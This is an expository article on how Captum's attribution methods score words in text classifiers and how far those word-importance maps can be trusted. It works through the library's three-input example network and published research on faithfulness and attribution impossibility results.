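# Captum attribution methods for text models and how far word-importance maps can be trusted

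## What a word-importance map claims and how the claim can be judged

Captum is an open-source library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Given a trained model and a single input, Captum computes a score for each part of the input, meant to express how much that part contributed to the model's output. For text, the scores are usually shown as colours, and the coloured text is called a word-importance map. If a model classifies a film review as negative, the map might show "dull" and "lifeless" in a strong shade and everything else pale, and a developer would take those two words as the reason for the classification. These maps are easy to make and believe, but it is much harder to find out whether the coloured words really drove the prediction.

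Facebook built the library to understand its own models. On launch day in October 2019, a PyTorch product manager told VentureBeat that a Facebook page can combine text, sound, video and links, and that the company wanted a visual way to see why a model made a given prediction. Facebook AI's announcement, *Open-sourcing Captum*, recommended the library to developers who need to troubleshoot a model and to researchers who want to compare methods. It also introduced Captum Insights, an interactive display for the scores. The developers retired Insights after version 0.8.0, so older tutorials that open it no longer run on the current release. As of July 2026, that release was 0.9.0, which piwheels' *captum* page dates to 17 April 2026.

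### From words to a probability

The typical model behind a word-importance map is a fine-tuned transformer, and the standard example is BERT, which Google published in 2018. BERT first learns from unlabelled text by predicting masked words from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Developers then fine-tune it by adding a small classifier on top and training all the parameters together on labelled examples.

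In the finished classifier, a tokenizer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table. In the smaller standard version of BERT, this embedding is a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds two more vectors to it, one for the token's position and one that marks which of two sentences it belongs to. In each of the twelve layers that follow, every token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others, so by the end the vector at "good" can reflect the "not" before it. BERT also places a special classification token at the start of every text. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) explains that this token's final vector, $\mathbf{h}$, represents the whole text and that the classifier works from it alone.

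The classifier multiplies $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix of learned weights and, in most versions, adds a constant for each class. This gives one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If a model gives a review a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 95%. A word that raises the positive logit from 2 to 4 raises that probability only to about 99%. The same word can therefore look important in a map that explains the logit and unimportant in one that explains the probability, so a map is ambiguous unless it is labeled with the output it explains.

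Many attribution methods rely on the gradient. For an output that depends on many input numbers, the gradient lists how fast the output would rise or fall per unit of change in each number, with the others held fixed. PyTorch computes all these slopes in one backward pass through the network, as it does in training. A review of 20 tokens, with 768 input numbers per token, has 20 × 768 = 15,360 slopes for one logit. To colour the words, a method must reduce these to one number per token.

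A gradient describes how the model's output responds to very small changes in its input, but a writer can't change a word by a very small amount. A point very close to the embedding of "good" generally doesn't correspond to any word. The gradient therefore describes the model's response to inputs that no writer could produce, and one has to test whether it also predicts the effect of real changes in wording.

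### Three readings of a coloured word

An attribution is a number that a given method assigns to an input feature for its share in a model's output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes this for a network with several outputs. The user picks a target, usually a class score, and the method returns one number per feature. Positive numbers mark features that raise the target, and negative numbers mark features that lower it. This definition leaves the meaning of "share" open, and a reader can interpret a coloured word in at least three ways.

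The output may be *sensitive* to the word, meaning that small changes to the word's embedding would change the logit. The word may have *contributed* to the output compared with a baseline, which is a reference input that represents "no information". Or the prediction may *depend on the word's presence*, meaning that removing the word would change the prediction.

Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivity from contribution with a toy model of savings. Two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$ grow to a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ in ten years. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if somebody has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, then against a baseline of zero the first contributed \$105,000 to the final capital and the second \$10,000. Both rankings are right, because sensitivity shows where to put new money and contribution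 shows where the final capital came from. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output.

In a nonlinear model, the slope can be zero even for an input that fully determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part, the slope is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Neural classifiers easily reach such flat regions. If a review is already so negative that another insult would not change the classifier's output, every insult in it may have a slope near zero.

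Contribution methods avoid this by comparing the input with the baseline. Several of them have a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. The scores therefore account for a definite quantity, but they also depend on the baseline, so the same word can get a different score if the baseline changes.

Most people who look at a coloured sentence probably have in mind whether a word's presence matters to the prediction, which neither slopes nor contributions establish. Suppose a classifier's "negative" score is 1 if a review contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, deleting either word alone leaves the score at 1, so neither word is necessary. A complete method that compares the review with an empty text still has to distribute a total of 1, and if it treats the two words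 alike, each gets 0.5. The method has made no error, but a reader who concludes from the 0.5 that the prediction depends on "awful" is wrong.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, have both properties. In any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, many pairs of models have identical attributions at an input but respond in arbitrarily different ways when a feature varies around its current value. Someone who sees only the attributions can't be sure of telling such models apart better than by random guessing. In particular, a score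 of zero doesn't guarantee that the output would stay the same if the feature changed.

This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative about a particular trained classifier. The paper's experiments used tables and images, and its theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline, so for text the result is more a warning than a measurement. The paper's practical advice still applies reasonably well to text. It recommends deciding what you want to know, then testing that directly by running the model many times on altered inputs. For example, to find out whether the prediction stays the same without "awful", you can delete the word and run the model again.

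Even that covers only one word at a time, as the review with two insults shows. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they studied, word scores can give the effect of deleting any group of words only if the model behaves linearly, with each word adding a fixed amount regardless of context. One of their film-review classifiers, a very shallow network, came close to this, and all the methods they compared agreed on it. A transformer mixes context into every token at every layer, so the same result should be less likely there.

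Two methods can therefore disagree without either being broken. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, every method makes assumptions, and a map is meaningful only together with the choices behind it, such as the baseline. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which most methods don't compute.

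### Faithful, plausible, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two terms that most later work uses to judge explanations. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. They suggest that the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but has little to do with what the model did.

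Jacovi and Goldberg reject asking people whether a map highlights the right words as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews naming a certain director tend to be negative. A faithful map would highlight the director's name, and a human judge would mark it down as odd. The same judge would accept a map that highlighted "boring", even if the model hardly used the word. Comparing the map with words that annotators have highlighted in advance has the same flaw, since annotators mark what a model *ought* to use. Agreement with people may count for something if an accurate classifier reads somewhat as they do, but relying on this assumes what the developer wanted to learn from the map.

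Showing that people work better with the explanations doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though every map misstated what the model relied on.

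*Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the opposing view that agreement with human rationales is the more principled standard where human understanding matters most, and it trains its explanations on such rationales. Its complaints about faithfulness tests are fair. Deleting tokens creates out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model may behave erratically on them. A network may also have a second way to reach the same answer, which hides the importance of whatever the tester removed. These are reasons to distrust a measurement of faithfulness, but they don't make plausibility a substitute for it, because training on human rationales rewards an explainer for leaving out the director's name.

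A word-importance map can't be checked against known labels, as a classifier's predictions can, because nobody has labels for which words a network with 110 million parameters actually used. If a map highlights "Tuesday" in a film review, either the model has learned to rely on an irrelevant word or the attribution method has made a mistake, and the map alone doesn't show which. Ancona and colleagues make this point about attribution methods in general.

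Researchers use indirect tests instead, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions only when they reason alike, so a faithful method must explain them alike. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only when its reasoning is similar, so explanations shouldn't vary much between near-identical inputs with the same output. The third is that some words matter more than others, independently of one another, so erasing the highlighted words should change the prediction. None of these assumptions is reliable. Two networks can surely reach the same answers through different reasoning, and the pair of insults above violates independence.

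Explanations should be stable, meaning that a map should change little when the input or the model changes in ways that should not matter. Stability is hard to test on text because a word cannot be changed imperceptibly. Instability can count against a map, but a stable map is not necessarily informative. A method that always highlights the longest word in the sentence would be stable and reveal nothing about the model, so stability is only weak evidence in a map's favor.

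Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no strictly faithful method will ever be found, and they ask for a graded notion of faithfulness that would let one call a method faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a concrete version, which requires that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated family of changes to the input, and that the model's training included changes of that kind. The second condition addresses erratic behaviour on damaged text, but it excludes many classifiers that were not trained to handle deletions.

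### What Captum computes

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sort the library's methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores each input feature for its contribution to the model's output. Layer attribution scores each neuron in a chosen layer for its contribution to the output. Neuron attribution scores each input feature for its effect on one hidden neuron. Text models need layer attribution because tokens enter the model as integer positions in a vocabulary list, and one can't take a gradient with respect to a list position. Gradient methods therefore usually compute attributions at the embedding layer.

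The methods share an interface. A developer creates an object for the chosen method, passes it the model, and calls the "attribute" function with the input, the target class and, if the method needs one, a baseline. Switching methods mostly means changing one name in the code, so a developer can easily compare several maps of one sentence. The developer could also easily keep only the map that looks best, which would be selection for plausibility.

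Some methods can also return a "convergence delta", the amount by which the attributions miss the total that completeness requires. A small delta means that the arithmetic is accurate, but not that the baseline was sensible or that the map is faithful. Captum has two separate metrics for those concerns, infidelity and sensitivity. Infidelity compares the attributions with how the output changes when the input changes. Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so it describes the explanation's stability rather than how sensitive the output is to a word.

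According to Captum's package page, a positive score means that the input contributed to the prediction, a negative score means the opposite, and zero means no contribution. This interpretation fits methods that use a baseline, but not a plain gradient, which can be zero even for the word that produced the prediction. It also doesn't guarantee what would happen if the word were deleted.

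## Captum's three-input example: how each method computes its scores

Captum's README, the introductory page that comes with its code, lists the scores that several attribution methods produce for a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. The network is small enough to check these scores by hand, which is impossible for a transformer. Developers apply the same methods to text classifiers, where the inputs are the numbers in the tokens' embeddings.

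The hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = -4x_1 - 3x_2 - 2x_3, \qquad h_2 = -x_1 + x_3, \qquad h_3 = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3.$$

Each value then passes through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output that the README calls target 0 is

$$f = 1 - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3).$$

The README draws its inputs at random between 0 and 1 from a fixed seed, so anyone can reproduce them. The first is about (0.296, 0.517, 0.252). Because no input is negative, $h_1$ never rises above zero, and the output simplifies to

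$$f = 1 - (2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3) - 2\max(0,\; x_3 - x_1).$$

Every input lowers the output in proportion to its size, and an extra penalty applies whenever $x_3$ exceeds $x_1$. A larger $x_1$ therefore lowers the output directly but can also prevent the penalty. Most of the disagreement between the methods comes from these two opposing effects.

In the README's first input, $x_1$ is slightly larger than $x_3$, so there is no penalty and the output is −2.149. The baseline is three zeros, which gives an output of 1. The methods that compare the input with the baseline therefore have to explain a change of −3.149.

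### Five ways to score one input

**Saliency** uses the gradient itself as the score. Near the first input the gradients are −2, −3 and −4, and Captum's suggested measure of importance is their absolute values. That ranks $x_3$ first, then $x_2$, then $x_1$, without weighting the gradients by the sizes of the inputs.

**Input X Gradient** multiplies each input by its slope, which gives −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007. Now $x_2$ ranks first, because it is about twice as large as $x_3$ and its slope is only a quarter smaller.

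**Integrated Gradients** starts at the baseline $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the input $x$, averaging the slopes along the way. It then multiplies each average slope by the distance that the input travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Captum replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen points. For the README's first input, it prints −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067, the same as Input X Gradient up to rounding. The scores match here because the hidden neurons have no constant terms, so scaling all the inputs up from zero by the same factor never switches a ReLU on or off, and the slopes stay the same along the line. In a transformer, the slopes change along the line, so the two methods give different scores.

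**Feature Ablation** replaces one input with its baseline value, runs the network again and records the difference in output. For $x_2$ and $x_3$ this gives −1.550 and −1.007, as before, but for $x_1$ it gives only −0.089. Setting $x_1$ to zero removes its direct effect of −0.592 but adds a penalty of −0.503, so the two changes nearly cancel. If $x_1$ is lowered gradually, the output rises over the first 0.044 of the decrease, until $x_1$ equals $x_3$, and then stays constant.

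The **Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the output. Then average over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the output with only the inputs in the set $S$ at their real values, and $d$ is the number of inputs, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

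Three inputs can be switched on in six orders. In the three orders where $x_1$ comes before $x_3$, switching on $x_1$ changes the output by −0.592. In the other three, the penalty is already present and $x_1$ removes it, so the change is −0.089. The average is −0.341. The same average for $x_3$ is −1.258. $x_2$ doesn't interact with the other inputs, so its change is −1.550 in every order.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
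|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (signed) | −2 | −3 | −4 | no meaning |
| Input X Gradient | −0.592 | −1.550 | −1.007 | −3.149 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.592 | −1.550 | −1.007 | −3.149 |
| Feature Ablation | −0.089 | −1.550 | −1.007 | −2.645 |
| Shapley value | −0.341 | −1.550 | −1.258 | −3.149 |

All of these numbers are correct. Saliency shows which input has the largest effect when nudged. Integrated Gradients divides the total change among the inputs, assuming they all grow together from zero. Ablation gives the effect of removing one input while the others stay, and the Shapley value gives the average effect of adding that input when the inputs are added in random order. If $x_1$ were a word, a map based on Integrated Gradients would assign it 19% of the total change, although removing it would undo less than 3%.

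### What a score of zero means

For the README's second input vector, about (0.689, 0.074, 0.867), the output is −4.421 and Integrated Gradients gives scores of 0, −0.222 and −5.199. The score for $x_1$ is zero even though $x_1$ is large and the network uses it twice. Raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the output by 2 through $h_2$, because it reduces the penalty, and lowers it by 2 through $h_3$, so the two effects cancel exactly. This contradicts the README's statement that a zero score means no contribution, at least in the ordinary sense of "contribution".

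Further down, the README gives one of the two contributions that cancel. It applies Neuron Conductance, a version of Integrated Gradients that follows each input's contribution through one chosen neuron. For the neuron $h_2$, it prints a score of 1.336 for $x_1$ (the exact value is 1.377; the sum over points is slightly off). $x_1$ therefore affects the network's computation, even though its contributions of 1.377 through one neuron and −1.377 through another cancel.

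Ablation also gives $x_1$ a score of zero, because the output stays at −4.421 for any value of $x_1$ between 0 and 0.867. But with $x_3$ set to zero, removing $x_1$ changes the output by 1.377. The Shapley value includes that case in its average and gives $x_1$ a score of −0.689. In text, $x_1$ would be like a word that has no effect in the sentence as written but a strong effect once some other word is removed.

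A Shapley value of zero can also mislead. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a function on data that lie on a ring, where one feature's SHAP score is zero at every data point even though the function depends on that feature. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. The version in this example fills in missing features with values drawn independently of the rest, so it also evaluates the function at points off the ring. The function's values at those points can cancel its real dependence on the feature when the score is computed. Sentences with some words removed also mostly fall outside the data, so the example is relevant to text models.

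### Completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance

Researchers have tried to choose between methods by listing properties a good method should have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, defines most of the properties in use.

In the table, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are complete, and ablation misses the total by 0.503, the size of the penalty that appears when $x_1$ is absent. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. It also requires a score of zero for any feature the function doesn't depend on. The README in effect reverses this second requirement by treating a zero score as meaning that the feature is unused, when the function may still depend on it.

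Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they compute that output differently. Any method that uses only outputs or true gradients has this property, but methods that work through a network layer by layer may lack it.

Completeness also needs a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a function that always returns the same number $c$. No feature matters, so every score must be zero, and the scores can't add up to the output itself unless $c$ is zero. The README network has such a constant, the 1 at the front of $f$, which belongs to none of the three inputs.

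These properties partly single out one method. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project. The theorem implies that only methods that integrate gradients along a path are complete, linear, implementation invariant and zero for unused features. Among these, Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight path, is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. But an average over several paths can also have all these properties, and the Shapley value is such an average. The paper compares the two methods on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller number at every point on the line, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. The paper concedes that preferring one of these results is somewhat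 subjective.

I would expect most people to choose differently depending on what the two numbers stand for.

 

Later work has not settled the choice of method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that papers of this kind start from different axioms, and that each usually concludes that only its own method satisfies all of them. It considers none of the axioms absolutely necessary. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves further uniqueness results for Integrated Gradients but still considers a single best method unlikely.

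### DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) propagate the output's score back through the layers according to fixed rules. Each needs only about one forward and one backward pass through the network.

DeepLift runs the network on the input and on the baseline and compares the two runs at every neuron. At each ReLU, it replaces the slope used in ordinary backpropagation with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. This is the Rescale rule, the only DeepLift rule that Captum supports. Because the ratio covers the whole step from baseline to input, it can be nonzero even if the ReLU is flat at the input. On the README network, DeepLift gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients in less time.

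The ratios depend on how the network arranges its calculation, which costs DeepLift its implementation invariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), both return 1. From a baseline of zeros, the value inside the outer ReLU of $f$ rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of output change to inner change is one half, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner value rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions.

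LRP has no second run to compare with. It treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what each one added. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the manual of another software package, gives the basic rule:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_l w_{il}\,a_l + b_i}\,R_i.$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of a lower neuron, $w_{ij}$ its weight into the upper neuron $i$, and $b_i$ that neuron's constant term. The epsilon rule, which Captum's code also includes, adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. For the README's first input, the basic rule again gives −0.592, −1.550 and −1.007. These add up to −3.149, but the output is −2.149. The difference of 1 is the constant term, whose share of the relevance never reaches an input. *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, from the documentation of the R package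 innsight, describes the decomposition as approximate for this reason.

### Averages over noise and over several baselines

GradientShap estimates SHAP values from gradients. It adds random noise to the input, picks a baseline at random from a set, picks a random point between the two, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline. The score is the average over several draws. Captum notes that this approximates SHAP values only if the features are independent and the model is linear between input and baseline. Words in a sentence are not independent and a transformer is not linear, so on text the scores only loosely approximate SHAP values.

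For the README's first input, $x_1$ scores −0.154 with four draws, compared with −0.592 under Integrated Gradients. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.09, about twice the gap of 0.044 between $x_1$ and $x_3$, so some noisy copies land on the far side of the bend, where $x_1$ has a slope of zero. The printed score is consistent with three of the four copies landing there.

DeepLiftShap runs DeepLift against each baseline in a set and averages the results. NoiseTunnel wraps any other method. It adds noise to the input several times, runs the method on each noisy copy and combines the scores. It can return their mean (SmoothGrad), the mean of their squares or their variance (VarGrad). Only the mean keeps the sign, so maps made with the other two can't show whether a word counted for or against the class.

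### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion is ablation with a sliding window. It replaces a block of neighbouring inputs with the baseline and moves the block along. Each input's score is the average output difference across the blocks that covered it. On the README's first input, a window of two gives scores of −1.639, −2.097 and −2.556. This ranks $x_3$ first, whereas ablating one input at a time ranks $x_2$ first. The ranking changes because $x_3$ is at the end of the row, so it is only replaced together with $x_2$, the most influential input. In text, a word could likewise look important because it is next to an important one.

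Shapley Value Sampling tries a limited number of random orders instead of all of them, 25 by default according to Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling*. It treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the developer supplies a mask that groups them. With 768-dimensional embeddings, each token would count as 768 features, so the mask has to group each token's numbers together.

LIME switches off random subsets of the features, records the outputs and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, whose coefficients are the scores. Subsets that resemble the original input usually get more weight in the fit. KernelSHAP is LIME with a particular choice of these weights that makes the coefficients Shapley values. The README's first input has only eight on-off combinations, and a linear fit that weights them equally gives the Shapley values, −0.341, −1.550 and −1.258. Equal weighting is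 enough here because the network's only interaction is between two inputs, but the choice of weights matters when three or more words interact.

By default, Captum's LIME uses only 50 altered copies of the input, and its *KernelShap* uses only 25. A review of 100 tokens has 100 coefficients to estimate, which 25 samples can't determine, so the default scores depend heavily on which subsets of tokens were sampled.

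### What the methods cost and which of them suit a transformer

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists how the amount of computation grows for most methods. A forward pass is one run of the model. For one class score on a 20-token text, with each token as one feature, the computation required is roughly as follows.

| Method | Passes for 20 tokens | Use on a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, Input X Gradient | 1 forward and backward | works on embeddings |
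| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and backward | works on embeddings |
| GradientShap | 1 forward and backward per draw | works on embeddings |
| DeepLift | about 1 forward and backward | needs a rule for every nonlinear step |
| LRP | about 1 forward and backward | needs a rule for every layer |
| NoiseTunnel | cost of the inner method times the number of copies | as the inner method |
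| Feature Ablation | 21 forward | works on tokens |
| Occlusion, window of 3 | 19 forward | works on phrases |
| Shapley value, all orders | about 5 × 10¹⁹ forward | out of reach |
| Shapley Value Sampling, 25 orders | about 500 forward | works on tokens |
| LIME, 50 samples | 50 forward | works on tokens |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 25 forward | works on tokens |

The perturbation methods only need the model's outputs, so they run on any architecture, but on text they feed it out-of-distribution inputs.

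A few of Captum's methods are for image networks. GradCAM averages gradients over the channels of a convolutional layer, which BERT doesn't have, and Guided GradCAM builds on GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution change how gradients pass through ReLUs. BERT uses a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU, so these two methods have nothing to change and return an ordinary gradient.

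### Why attention and normalisation are hard for rule-based methods

DeepLift and LRP suit networks that alternate weighted sums with simple curves. In a weighted sum with fixed weights, it is clear how much each input added. A transformer's attention step has no fixed weights. The model computes three matrices from the token vectors, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and combines them:

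$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The output $O$ is a product of two quantities that both depend on the text, and nothing in the arithmetic determines how to divide the credit for a product between its factors.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem. They subtract the mean from a token's vector and divide by its standard deviation, so doubling every number in the vector leaves the result practically unchanged. For any function with that property, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives zero. A rule that followed the gradient would therefore assign the vector below a total relevance of zero, regardless of how much the layer received from above. LRP needs special rules for both kinds of layer when it is adapted to transformers.

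*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop, tests two such adaptations. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. CP-LRP treats the attention weights $A$ as constants and sends all the relevance through $V$. The paper's simplest example is the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4. If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP splits the output of 24 into 12 for $x_3$ and 12 for $x_1x_2$, so the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradients are the same in both cases, and so are the scores from ablation, which gives each input 24, and Integrated Gradients, which gives each 8.

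To see whether this matters in trained networks, You and colleagues trained two small attention networks on images of handwritten digits. The networks had no softmax and differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, whereas implementation invariance would require 1. The experiment doesn't carry over directly to BERT, because an ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two matrix products, so they can't be reordered.

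The BERT experiments tested how well each method predicts the effect of masking one token at a time, which is the same as ablation. They used two sets of film reviews, the short sentences of SST and the longer reviews of IMDB.

| Method | Correlation with masking, SST | Correlation with masking, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

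CP-LRP outperforms AttnLRP on SST, though the difference on IMDB is negligible. The SST result suggests that passing relevance back through the softmax does harm, and replacing AttnLRP's softmax rule layer by layer helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. offer two reasons for the harm. When all the attention scores are equal, the softmax still returns equal positive weights, so LRP spreads relevance over tokens that may have no effect. The rule also relies on a linear approximation, which can't predict what happens when a token is removed entirely.

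The result for Integrated Gradients is more surprising, since it satisfies the axioms that LRP violates. The set-up may partly explain this, because masking a token and moving its embedding to a baseline are different comparisons. You and colleagues also rescaled every map to add up to one. If a map's raw total is negative, this reverses all its signs, which could pull an average correlation towards zero. Even so, an average this close to zero gives a developer no reason to expect a method with good axioms to predict the effect of deleting a word.

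### What completeness leaves open

The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published in PNAS in January 2024 explains why completeness and linearity are so little help here. A case with one feature contains the main idea. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and three functions:

$$g_A(t) = t, \qquad g_B(t) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.75), \qquad g_C(t) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5).$$

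All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But if the feature rises from 1 to 1.1, the first function rises to 1.1, the second falls to 0.8 and the third stays at 1. Linearity extends this to many features. When one of these functions is a term in a larger sum, the feature's score still depends only on that term, and completeness makes it equal to the term's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The score doesn't constrain the term's values at any other point.

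The example also illustrates two conditions of the theorem. First, the set of possible models must include functions that bend between the baseline and the input. A few ReLUs are enough for that, but if every model were a straight line, the score would determine the slope. Second, the feature must be able to take values other than its baseline and input values, as a number in an embedding can. A word that is either present or absent doesn't meet this condition, but its score can still differ from the effect of deleting it when words interact. In the README's example, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is four times as large as the effect of removing it.

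Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even if a method has both properties, this doesn't allow anyone to infer the model's behaviour. Integrated Gradients has both, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they summarise it as proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once.

One possible reply is to give up completeness and linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, learns scores that only matter relative to one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Its appendix proves that the method is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Experiments are still needed to test whether the scores predict anything.

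*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because nobody should expect one number per feature to describe a highly nonlinear model. It proves that such scores also fail on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Groups are a natural idea for text, where "not" and "good" must be read together, but someone has to choose the groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also starts from correlated features and gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

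The most useful reply is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which examines how much one must know about a model for its explanations to be informative. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Its results concern tabular data. For differentiable functions, a gradient is uninformative even if one knows that no slope exceeds a certain limit, because the function can change direction immediately next to the input. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slopes change. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees when their depth is unlimited, but become informative when it is limited.

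It is also enough to know that the gradient is stable near the one input in question. In the README network, the slope of −2 for $x_1$ at the first input holds until $x_1$ has fallen by 0.044, and the slope of zero at the second input holds until $x_1$ has risen by 0.178. Each slope is therefore an exact prediction within a known range. A word-importance map for BERT gives no such range, and replacing one word with another changes 768 numbers at once.

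## Captum's film-review and BERT demonstrations: from scores to coloured words

Captum's *FAQ* refers developers who work with text to two tutorials, one on film reviews and one on BERT. Both compute Integrated Gradients and end with coloured sentences, and other notebooks follow much the same steps. But neither tutorial explains a BERT classifier's predictions, and in both, turning the raw scores into colours involves choices that a reader can't see in the finished map.

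The film-review model in Captum's tutorial is a small convolutional network. It looks up a 100-number embedding for each word, slides filters over short runs of neighbouring words and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. It then computes a single logit from these responses, which a sigmoid function converts into the probability that the review is positive.

Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* uses a question-answering model that takes a question and a passage together and gives every token two logits, one for starting the answer and one for ending it. In the tutorial's example, the question is "What is important to us?" and the passage is a sentence that ends in "support humans of all kinds". The model correctly selects the words from "to include" to "kinds".

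For a BERT classifier, most of the code stays the same, but the model returns one logit per class and the developer must pass a class index as the "target". Potts (2022) does this in a Stanford course notebook for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with the classes negative, neutral and positive. TextAttack's *Explain Attacking BERT models using CAptum* does the same for a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic.

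### Scoring embeddings instead of token numbers

Integrated Gradients needs points between the baseline and the text, but the tokens' vocabulary numbers have no useful order. If padding is number 0 and "good" is number 2,000, the halfway point is whatever token is number 1,000, and most other points are fractions that match no token. A program can instead move gradually from one embedding to another, because embeddings are vectors.

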